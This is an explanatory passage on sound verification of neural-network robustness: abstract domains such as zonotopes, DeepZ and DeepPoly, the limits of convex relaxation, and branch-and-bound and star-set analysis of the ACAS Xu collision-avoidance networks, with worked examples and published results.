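The runway network has twelve hidden neurons, but an image classifier has hundreds or thousands. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) showed in *AI2* that forward analysis can still prove useful properties at that size. Their analyser, also called AI2, was the first sound tool to handle convolutional networks, a standard design for images. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the picture, and the same weights apply to every patch. The layer is still an affine step followed by ReLUs, so the method from the previous sections applies.

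### What AI2 proved

AI2 analysed classifiers for two sets of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and birds. The fully connected networks ranged from three layers of 20 neurons to nine layers of 200. The convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

The property was local robustness to brightening, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues in the previous section. Each pixel within δ of full brightness may get brighter, independently of the others. For one picture of an 8 and δ = 0.085, 84 pixels can change, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible pictures at a computer's usual precision. Gehr and colleagues combined ten images from each collection with six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, for 60 properties per network.

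On the largest fully connected MNIST network, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties. Zonotopes, which the next part explains, proved 43, so at least 32 of the 49 alarms from boxes were false. A variant that keeps up to 64 zonotopes instead of one proved 45. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes proved 35. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved no properties at δ = 0.025 or above, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at 0.025 and 0.045.

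With zonotopes, AI2 took less than ten seconds on average to check a property of a fully connected MNIST network. Checks on the convolutional networks took up to a minute and a half for MNIST and up to an hour for CIFAR-10. With general polyhedra, which are more precise, the analysis took several days even on the smallest networks. Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex, the complete tool that Katz and colleagues had published in 2017, with a limit of one hour per property. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, Reluplex proved 3 of the 60 properties, while AI2 proved 57 using sets of 64 zonotopes. Reluplex proved none on the nine-layer network, but it found real violations there, which forward analysis alone doesn't do.

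Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences, which are ways of training a network to resist attacks. The fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, computes one direction in which to change an image and takes a step in that direction. The images along this step form a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly. They measured how long a segment AI2 could prove safe. The average over 20 images was 0.026 for an ordinary convolutional network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for a defence that trains on images attacked in several small steps. These lengths are lower bounds on the networks' actual robustness, so a short one can also mean that the analysis was imprecise.

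### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by a centre plus a sum of noise terms:

x = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₚeₚ.

A zonotope represents each neuron's value as x = c + a₁e₁ + … + aₚeₚ, where c and the coefficients a₁ to aₚ are fixed and each noise term eᵢ can take any value in [−1, 1]. The range of x is therefore c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Neurons can share noise terms, which record how their values depend on each other. For local robustness, the analysis starts with one noise term per pixel. A pixel with the value 0.4 that may change by up to 0.1 becomes 0.4 + 0.1e₁.

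Zonotopes lose no precision in affine layers. If two neurons are c + a·e₁ and d + b·e₁, their sum is (c + d) + (a + b)·e₁, and multiplying by a weight or adding a bias also gives an expression of the same form. For example, if x lies in [2, 4], boxes compute x − x as [2, 4] − [2, 4] = [−2, 2]. A zonotope represents x as 3 + e₁, so x − x is (3 + e₁) − (3 + e₁), which is exactly 0.

This removes the first false alarm in this reference, which came from the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 with x in [0, 1]. Here x is 0.5 + 0.5e₁, which is never negative, so both ReLUs leave it unchanged. The two copies cancel, and the output is exactly 0.5.

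An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. AI2 uses an existing method that works in many domains. The method cuts the zonotope in two where the neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron to zero in the negative part, leaves the other part unchanged, and encloses both in one zonotope. The two parts are usually not zonotopes, so the cut loses precision, and joining them usually loses more. AI2 also has to process a layer's ReLUs one after another.

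In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced this with a direct formula in a tool called DeepZ. For an input x in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope λ. The slope can be any number from 0 to 1, and the aim is to make the strip between the lines as narrow as possible.

The difference ReLU(x) − λx equals −λl at x = l, 0 at x = 0, and (1 − λ)u at x = u, and it changes linearly between these points. Its smallest value is therefore 0, and its largest is whichever of −λl and (1 − λ)u is greater. Raising λ increases −λl and decreases (1 − λ)u, so the strip is narrowest where they are equal:

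λ = u/(u − l), with the height h = −lu/(u − l).

The output is λx plus some amount between 0 and h. Half of h goes into the centre and the other half into a new noise term:

y = λx + h/2 + (h/2)·e_new.

As an example, let x = 1 + 2e₁, so that x lies in [−1, 3]. Then λ = 3/4 and h = 3/4, and the output is

y = 0.75·(1 + 2e₁) + 0.375 + 0.375e₂ = 1.125 + 1.5e₁ + 0.375e₂.

The zonotope gives y the range [−0.75, 3], which is wider than the [0, 3] that boxes give. The zonotope helps when a later layer combines y with other neurons that depend on e₁. For x − y, the zonotope gives [−1, 0.75] and boxes give [−4, 3], while the true range is [−1, 0]. The symbolic domain from the previous section does no better than boxes here, because it discards the whole expression at an unstable ReLU.

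The new noise term can cause a false alarm. This happens in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 if x ranges over [−1, 1] instead. Both ReLUs are now unstable, and each gets its own noise term, so their outputs are 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₃. Subtracting them cancels the x terms but not e₂ and e₃, so the analysis gives [0, 1] for the network's output. This range includes 0, which is outside the safe set y > 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm. The zonotope loses part of the dependence between the two identical neurons, though its range is still tighter than the [−0.5, 1.5] that boxes give.

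### DeepZ and DeepPoly on the same images

The DeepZ formula for a ReLU changes only that neuron's expression and takes time proportional to the number of noise terms, so a computer can process all the ReLUs of a layer in parallel. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and proved more properties. The perturbation was now the standard one from the first section, where every pixel may change by up to ε in either direction. On a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

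DeepPoly followed in January 2019. Its region for an unstable ReLU is never larger in area than the zonotope's strip. For the interval [−1, 3], the strip has area 3 and DeepPoly's region has area 2. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues compared the two tools on large convolutional networks, all trained with a method, described in a later section, that makes proofs easier.

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Average time, DeepZ | Average time, DeepPoly |
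|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

At a perturbation of 0.1, DeepPoly took ten times as long as DeepZ on the first network and proved nothing more. At 0.3, it took about five times as long and proved six percentage points more. A larger perturbation makes more ReLUs unstable, so the choice of approximation matters more. The larger perturbation also slows DeepZ down, because each unstable ReLU adds a noise term.

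On fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way, DeepPoly was faster and more precise than DeepZ. At ε = 0.01, it proved 69% of the properties of an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times as fast. The gap was largest on a network with the S-shaped activation function tanh. At ε = 0.015, DeepZ proved 1% of that network's properties and DeepPoly proved 94%, so nearly all of DeepZ's alarms were false.

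Singh and colleagues conclude that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors in their tests, but their table has an exception at ε = 0.2. On a smaller convolutional network, DeepZ also proved slightly more at perturbations up to 0.1. A smaller area at each ReLU usually improves the final bound, but not always.

The same experiments also covered rotation, the first section's example of an input set that no box fits well. The task was to prove that a network with 610 hidden neurons recognises a particular picture of a 3 after every pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the picture is then rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. One box around all the resulting pictures was far too large, so Singh and colleagues divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree and ran DeepPoly on a box for each. The proof still failed when they computed each box in a single step of interval arithmetic,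 but succeeded when they divided each range into 300 parts, bounded the pictures in each part and enclosed the results in one box. Computing the boxes took about two and a half minutes, and the 220 runs of DeepPoly took five and a half.

### How many alarms can be false

If DeepPoly proves 43% of the properties, the other 57% are alarms, and the table does not show how many of them are false. Researchers usually estimate that number with an attack, a search for an input in X that the network gets wrong. A common attack is projected gradient descent, which changes the image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping it within the allowed distance of the original.

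An image is safe if the analysis proves the property, unsafe if the attack succeeds, and undecided if neither happens. A sound analysis never proves a property that an attack has broken, so it raises an alarm on every image where the attack succeeds. Because those alarms are real, any false alarms must be among the undecided images, and the undecided share is an upper bound on the share of false alarms.

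*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures needed for this calculation. The next table covers two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1. One network was trained to make proofs easier, and the other was trained on attacked images. The "fast" analysis propagates one lower and one upper line per ReLU, much as DeepPoly does. The next part describes the "tightest" analysis. All shares include images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation.

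| Share of test images | Trained for proofs | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 13.39% | 15.86% |
| Not proved by the fast analysis | 18.32% | 71.34% |
| Not proved by the tightest analysis | 17.24% | 61.59% |
| Not robust, by an exact solver | 14.45% | between 16.25% and 34.37% |

For the network trained for proofs, the fast analysis leaves 18.32 − 13.39 = 4.93% of the images undecided, so false alarms make up at most 4.93% of the images, or about 27% of all alarms. Because the exact solver finished on this network, we know the true figure is 18.32 − 14.45 = 3.87% of the images, or about 21% of the alarms. The remaining 1.06% have real violations that the attack missed.

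For the network trained on attacked images, the undecided share is 55.48%. The exact solver did not always finish within its limit of one hour per image, so the table gives a range. It proved that at least 65.63% of the images are robust, so at least 71.34 − 34.37 = 36.97% of the images are false alarms, which is more than half of this network's alarms. Yet the attack succeeds on this network almost as rarely as on the other network.

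### Why better approximations of one ReLU stop helping

For a single ReLU with input x in [l, u], the smallest convex region that encloses the graph is a triangle. Its sides are the two lower lines y = 0 and y = x, and the upper line that DeepPoly uses. For [−1, 3], its area is 1.5, half that of the zonotope's strip. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines, but linear programming can use both and find the best bound that all the lines together allow.

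Salman and colleagues showed that many existing analyses, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, approximate this triangle or something larger, so none of them can give better bounds than the full triangle does. They then computed the full triangle's bounds by solving linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 processor-years on a cluster of 1,000 processors.

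The improvement was small. For the network trained on attacked images, the share of unproved images fell from 71.34% to 61.59%, but according to the exact solver, at most 34.37% are not robust. At least 27% of the images are therefore false alarms that no analysis of this type can remove. Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation that each method could prove safe. On MNIST networks not trained for proofs, it was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation at which the attack succeeded, and the true limit lies between the two.

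In the network with two identical ReLUs, the analysis does not record that the two outputs are equal, even though each triangle is as small as it can be. For x in [−1, 1], the triangle allows each output to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 when x = 0. One output can therefore be 0.5 while the other is 0, and the analysis gets the same range [0, 1] as the zonotope.

### Several ReLUs at once

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which encloses up to k ReLUs of a layer in one joint region. In the paper's example, two ReLUs have inputs x₁ and x₂ that each range over [−2, 2] but together satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, so the possible pairs form a diamond. This happens, for example, when x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b, with a and b in [−1, 1].

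Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs. The upper line of each triangle is y = 0.5x + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.5·(x₁ + x₂) + 2,

and since x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, the bound on y₁ + y₂ is 3.

The joint analysis divides the diamond into four parts according to the signs of x₁ and x₂. In each part both ReLUs are linear, so it is enough to look at the corners. These are the four corners of the diamond and its centre. At (2, 0) and (0, 2) the sum of the outputs is 2, and at the other three points it is 0. The smallest convex region that contains all five cases satisfies

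y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.5·(x₁ + x₂) + 1,

which gives the exact bound of 2. If the safe set required the sum to stay below 2.5, the triangles would cause a false alarm and the joint region would prove the property. The joint region also solves the problem of the two identical ReLUs, because it contains only points with equal outputs.

With k neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, so k has to stay small. The practical gain also depends on the network. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, called the improvement marginal on the one robustly trained MNIST network tested and on CIFAR-10 in its published assessment. Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published PRIMA, another method that treats several neurons jointly, in 2022.

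Grouping ReLUs does not help if only one of them is unstable. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the larger of two numbers in [0, 1] as an example. A network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The input of the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper line gives

x₂ + 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5·(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5,

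which can be as large as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. There is no other unstable ReLU to group this one with, so k-ReLU also gives 1.5.

The triangle uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not the individual values of x₁ and x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, the ReLU's output cannot exceed 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to this bound gives exactly 1. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues generalized this idea in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). They derived the tightest convex region for a single ReLU in terms of all the inputs to its affine step, when these inputs range over a box. Their method still treats one neuron at a time, but the limit that Salman and colleagues found does not apply to it.

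Mao and colleagues also proved that treating more neurons jointly cannot remove all false alarms, even if the analysis computes the smallest possible convex region for every whole layer. In their example, the first layer's two outputs u₁ and u₂ can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex region containing the first two points must also contain (1, 1), their midpoint. The rest of the network computes y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1 but which equals 0 at (1, 1). If the safe set is y > 0.5, every analysis that passes a convex region from layer to layer raises a false alarm. Multiplying the output weights by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large.

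An analysis can instead enclose several consecutive layers in one region. This is exact if the region covers the entire network. But for any fixed fraction below 100% of the layers, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the analysis fails. They do this by inserting layers that only copy their inputs. They checked all their proofs in Lean.

Dividing the input set into parts, as with the rotated 3, tightens the bounds, and with enough parts they become exact. Mao and colleagues compared how many parts different analyses need in the worst case when they split at unstable ReLUs. The tightest layer-by-layer analysis never needs more parts than an analysis that treats each ReLU alone, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. However, it takes much more computation per part, and the comparison is theoretical.

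### Sharing proofs between properties

A more precise domain removes false alarms, but some tasks are hard because they require a very large number of proofs. One example is proving robustness to arbitrary changes in any three pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form about 80 million triples. Tools for this task need fewer proofs if they verify larger groups of pixels, because a proof for a group covers every triple in it. They can still need tens of thousands of proofs for one image.

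These proofs resemble each other, so an analyser can save work by checking inclusion at a hidden layer. Suppose it has already proved that every point of a box T at layer k leads to a safe output. For a new input set, it propagates a shape to layer k. If that shape lies inside T, its outputs are also safe, and the analyser can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues to the output. The result is sound in both cases.

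To build T, the analyser first proves an ordinary robustness property of the same image. It then enlarges the resulting box at layer k as long as analysing the remaining layers still gives a proof.

In August 2026, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when this saves time. Let L be the number of layers, r the number of input sets to check, m the number of stored boxes, and ρ the share of input sets whose shape fits inside one of them. If every layer takes the same time ν, the analysis becomes faster by a factor of

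1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

The constants λ and η describe how long it takes to build a stored box and to compare a shape with it. The last term is the saving, which is 0.8 · 5/7, or about 0.57, in a seven-layer network with k = 2 and ρ = 0.8. If the other two terms were zero, the analysis would be about 2.3 times as fast.

Checking at an earlier layer skips more work, but fewer shapes fit inside the stored box there. Das and colleagues explain the poorer fit with unstable ReLUs. If a shape lies inside T, every neuron that is unstable for the shape is also unstable for T. A box that covers many different shapes therefore has all of their unstable neurons, and each one makes the remaining analysis less precise, until the box can no longer be proved safe. In later layers, the shapes usually have more stable neurons in common. This is necessary for many shapes to fit in one provably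 safe box, but not sufficient. In two CIFAR-10 networks, most neurons in the early layers were stable for nearly all the shapes, but few shapes fitted inside the stored box.

Das and colleagues tested the method on up to 75,000 input sets for each of ten images per network, with both boxes and zonotopes. The existing strategy stores one box at each of layers 2 and 3. It made the analysis up to 1.91 times as fast when many shapes fitted inside these boxes, but up to 14% slower when almost none did, because the comparisons were wasted.

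Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 input sets per image, then uses the formula to decide how many boxes to store, if any, and at which layers. Its largest speedup was a factor of 2.10, on an MNIST network trained to resist changes to a patch of the image, where 98.6% of the shapes fitted. On an MNIST network trained on attacked images, only 0.5% of the shapes fitted with the fixed strategy, which slowed the zonotope analysis down. With FastCert, 88.7% fitted and the analysis ran 1.17 times as fast. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, no shapes fitted at any layer that FastCert tried, and the trial made the analysis about 1% slower.

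## Aircraft collision avoidance and how an alarm is settled

Researchers have tried many ways of settling an alarm on one family of small networks, a prototype for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. The system gives an unmanned aircraft turning instructions when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near.

### The ACAS Xu networks

An earlier version of the system looks up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

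Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the direction θ in which the intruder lies and its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. The previous advice, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine values, determine which network to use. There is one network for each of the 45 combinations.

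Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score determines the advice, whereas the classifiers in the previous sections pick the class with the highest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The third says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". As sets,

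X is the set of inputs with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π, own speed from 980 to 1200 and intruder speed from 960 to 1200. S is the set of outputs in which at least one turn has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

X is a box, so the first shape encloses it exactly. S is harder to check because it doesn't specify which turn must have the lower score. An analyser can prove the property by showing that one turn, say strong left, always scores lower than "clear of conflict". But the turn that scores lower may be a left turn on one part of X and a right turn on another. If no single turn scores lower on all of X, this check raises a false alarm even if its bounds are exact.

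### Looking for a real violation

After an alarm, the easiest check is to run the network on some inputs from X. A single unsafe output shows that the alarm is real. The inputs can be random or come from a gradient search, such as the attack described in the previous section.

If the search finds no violation, the property is still undecided. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, tried a well-known gradient attack on 40 ACAS Xu properties that all had violations. The attack found violations of 6 properties when started from 10 random inputs, and of 24 when started from 50. Their tool, ReluVal, which combines a search with forward analysis, found violations of all 40.

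Someone then has to decide what a violation means. Property 8 concerns a network used when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". It requires the network to repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network does neither and disagrees with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

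Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues reported violations on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the behaviour was judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

A reported violation can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues left two networks out of their test of property 2 because the violations that Katz and colleagues' tool reported for those networks came from rounding errors. Running the network on the reported input is a useful last check.

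### Cutting the input set into parts

If the search fails, the analyser can cut X into parts and analyse each one. Proving the property on every part proves it on X. The intervals are narrower on a smaller part, so the analysis includes fewer combinations of values that never occur together.

An example network has one input x between 0 and 4, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and the output y = h₁ − h₂ + 2. The safe set is y > 0. The actual output rises from 2 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 3, so it is always in the safe set. Interval arithmetic gives the following bounds.

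| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [−1, 6] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [1, 4] |
| [2, 4] | [2, 4] | [1, 3] | [1, 5] |

The analysis raises an alarm on the whole interval, but both halves pass the check. When the interval is split into four parts of length 1, the smallest lower bound is 2, which is exact.

Cutting also helps find violations. Changing the constant 2 in the output to −0.6 makes the property false near x = 0. By default, ReluVal tests the midpoint of each part that raises an alarm. The output is 0.4, which is safe, at the midpoint of the whole interval, x = 2, and at the midpoints of the two halves. Both halves still raise alarms, so the analyser cuts them again. At 0.5, the midpoint of [0, 1], the output is −0.1, which violates the property, so the alarm is real.

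This process ends when the property holds with a margin, because the size of a part limits the width of its output interval. Let w be the length of the part's longest side. An affine step multiplies the width of the widest interval by at most the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron in the layer, and a ReLU never widens an interval. The output interval is therefore at most L·w wide, where L is the product of these factors over all layers.

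Suppose every real output is at least m, where m is positive. The output interval contains at least one real output, so its lower end is at least m − L·w, which is positive when w is less than m/L. In the example, the factors are 1 and 2, so L = 2, and m is also 2. This guarantees success for parts shorter than 1, although parts of length 2 were short enough.

Without a margin, the analyser is not guaranteed to stop. For example, if the safe set is y ≥ 0 and the network's smallest actual output is exactly 0, the analyser may keep cutting the input set into smaller pieces forever.

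Splitting every input's range becomes impractical when there are many inputs, because cutting each of d ranges into N pieces gives Nᵈ boxes. With ten pieces per input, the five inputs of ACAS Xu give a manageable 100,000 boxes, but even two pieces per pixel give about 10²³⁶ boxes for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

A tool can avoid many of these boxes by cutting only where an alarm remains and by choosing carefully which input to cut. ReluVal bounds how fast the output can change with each input, multiplies this bound by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. Compared with taking the inputs in turn, this reduced the average number of successive cuts by only 11% but the running time by up to 96%, because each further cut can double the number of boxes.

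Cutting the input range into pieces can also show where a property holds when it doesn't hold over the whole range. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs of an ACAS Xu network and let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn throughout. ReluVal divided the range into about 262,000 pieces. It proved the property up to 6,402 feet and found violations in the pieces beyond that distance.

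### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

For networks with many inputs, tools usually split on unstable ReLUs instead. Let z be the input of one such ReLU. The ReLU is linear for z ≥ 0 and for z < 0, so it needs no approximation in either case. Every input in X belongs to one of the two cases, so proving the property in both proves it on X.

In the previous section, the zonotope analysis raised a false alarm on the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 with x in [−1, 1] because it gave each ReLU its own noise term. Splitting the input range at 0 removes the alarm. Both ReLUs output x when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0, so the network outputs exactly 0.5 in either case.

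Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound. The tool keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin by which its outputs are safe.
2. If the bound is positive, the case is proved.
3. Otherwise, look for a violation, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none, choose an unstable ReLU and add its two cases to the list.

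The property holds if the list becomes empty. Any sound forward analysis can compute the lower bound in the first step if it can use the sign conditions that define the case.

Branch and bound makes forward analysis complete. A network has a finite number K of ReLUs, so after at most K successive splits every sign in a case is fixed. The case is then a linear program, as in the NP-completeness argument of the first section. Solving it gives the exact smallest margin among the inputs that satisfy the sign conditions. Either this margin is safe or the solution is an input that violates the property. Unlike input splitting, this works even if the property holds with zero margin.

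Splitting can produce up to 2ᴷ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Far fewer are usually needed, because fixing one neuron's sign narrows the intervals of other neurons and makes some of them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs made all the rest stable.

The running time still grows quickly with the size of the input set. On one ACAS Xu network, the tool took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same for changes of up to 0.01 around a certain input, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1 around the same input.

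### ReluVal and Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, searches directly for an input in X with an unsafe output instead of propagating shapes. The affine steps, the limits on the inputs and the condition for an unsafe output are all linear constraints, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs by giving each one two variables, for the values before and after the function. These values may temporarily break the ReLU relation, and Reluplex repairs them one ReLU at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

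Reluplex checked ten properties on 171 property-network pairs. It proved the property in 130 pairs, reported violations in 36, and ran out of time on 5. For each property, the longest chain of splits averaged between 21 and 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in a network.

ReluVal combines forward analysis with input splitting. It propagates symbolic expressions much like those in the runway example. When the check fails, it tests the midpoint of the input set and splits the set. Wang and colleagues ran both tools on the ten properties. For each property, the table gives the total time over all networks tested.

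| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | over 123 h | 4.1 h |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 34 | 34 h | 33 h |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 9.7 h | 5.3 h |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 3.9 h | 7 min |
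| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 6.4 h | 4 min |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 61 h | 47 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | over 24 h | 2.6 h |
| 8. The same, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 12 h | 40 s |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 32 h | 4.3 h |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 6.6 h | 11 s |

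ReluVal settled all ten properties, as well as five new ones, while Reluplex ran out of time on properties 1 and 7. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times, but the tools were about equally fast on property 2, while ReluVal was more than 4,700 times as fast on property 6. Over the ten properties, ReluVal took 49 hours in total and Reluplex took more than 313, about six times as long.

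Part of the difference arises because ReluVal can analyse the parts of an input set independently, on several processor cores at once, which Reluplex does not do. The networks also suit ReluVal because they have only five inputs. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust at the smallest perturbation tested and 721 at twice that size. At larger perturbations, the share fell quickly towards zero and more checks ran out of time.

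### Computing the exact output set

Splitting can also produce the exact set of outputs. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do this with star sets in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Like a zonotope, a star is a centre plus fixed vectors with variable coefficients. Its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear constraints instead of ranging independently over [−1, 1], so a star can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides.

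An affine step changes the star's centre and vectors but not its constraints. At an unstable ReLU, the exact analysis splits the star in two, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to the first half and z < 0 to the second. It sets the neuron to zero in the second half and continues with both. The output set is the union of all the stars that reach the last layer.

As a small example, let the input be x = a with a in [−1, 1], and let the output be y = ReLU(x). The analysis produces one star with y = a and 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, and another with y = 0 and −1 ≤ a < 0. If outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe, only the first star contains unsafe outputs, and they occur when 0.8 ≤ a ≤ 1. Since x = a, the violating inputs are exactly those from 0.8 to 1.

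The same method works in larger networks because the same coefficients describe both an input and its output. Tran and colleagues tested a property that one ACAS Xu network violates. The exact output set consisted of 421 stars, of which 60 reached the unsafe region. The tool converted these 60 stars into the complete set of violating inputs in about a second.

A faster, approximate version keeps a single star. It encloses each unstable ReLU in the triangle from the previous section and uses linear programs to bound each neuron. Tran and colleagues compared both versions with zonotopes and with DeepPoly's ReLU bounds, which they implemented in their own tool. The table covers 17 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. The exact analysis proved that the property holds in every case, so every alarm in the table is false.

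| Analysis | Proved | False alarms | Time per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5 | 12 | about 0.1 s or less |
| DeepPoly bounds | 6 | 11 | 5 to 6 s |
| One star | 14 | 3 | 6 to 14 s |
| Exact stars, 90 cores | 17 | 0 | 6 s to 25 min |

The zonotope analysis is so fast that it makes sense to try it first and use the others only after an alarm. A later version of the method, in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*, runs a zonotope analysis before the star analysis so that it solves fewer linear programs.

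On average, the exact analysis was 19 times as fast as Reluplex on these combinations, largely because it ran in parallel. For one combination, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the exact analysis took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten.

The number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU, so large input sets are a problem. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports tests of the exact star method on all 45 networks. On property 1, whose input set is large, the analysis timed out on 31 networks, although another tool, Marabou, proved the property on all 45. On property 3, the analysis finished on every network, proving the property on 42 and finding violations on three. These must be the three that Katz and colleagues left out when they proved the property on the other 42. The three networks are for situations where the previous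 advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

Better implementations have since made the ACAS Xu benchmarks easy to verify. According to Urban and Miné, the tool nnenum, which improves on the exact star method, verifies all of them in less than ten minutes on a laptop.

### Working backwards from an unsafe output

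Forward analysis uses the safe set only in the final check, after it has computed its bounds. After an alarm, the analyser can assume that the output is unsafe and work out what this implies for earlier layers. If the assumption leads to a contradiction, the analyser has proved the property without any splitting.

For example, the one-input network above has output y = h₁ − h₂ + 2, and the forward analysis of the whole interval gave h₁ in [0, 4] and h₂ in [0, 3]. If y is unsafe, then h₁ − h₂ + 2 ≤ 0, so h₂ is at least h₁ + 2. Since h₁ is never negative, h₂ must be at least 2. Since h₂ is at most 3, h₁ must be at most 1.

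The analyser then goes back through the ReLUs. The value h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) can be at least 2 only if x is at least 3, while h₁ = ReLU(x) can be at most 1 only if x is at most 1. No input meets both conditions, so the output is never unsafe.

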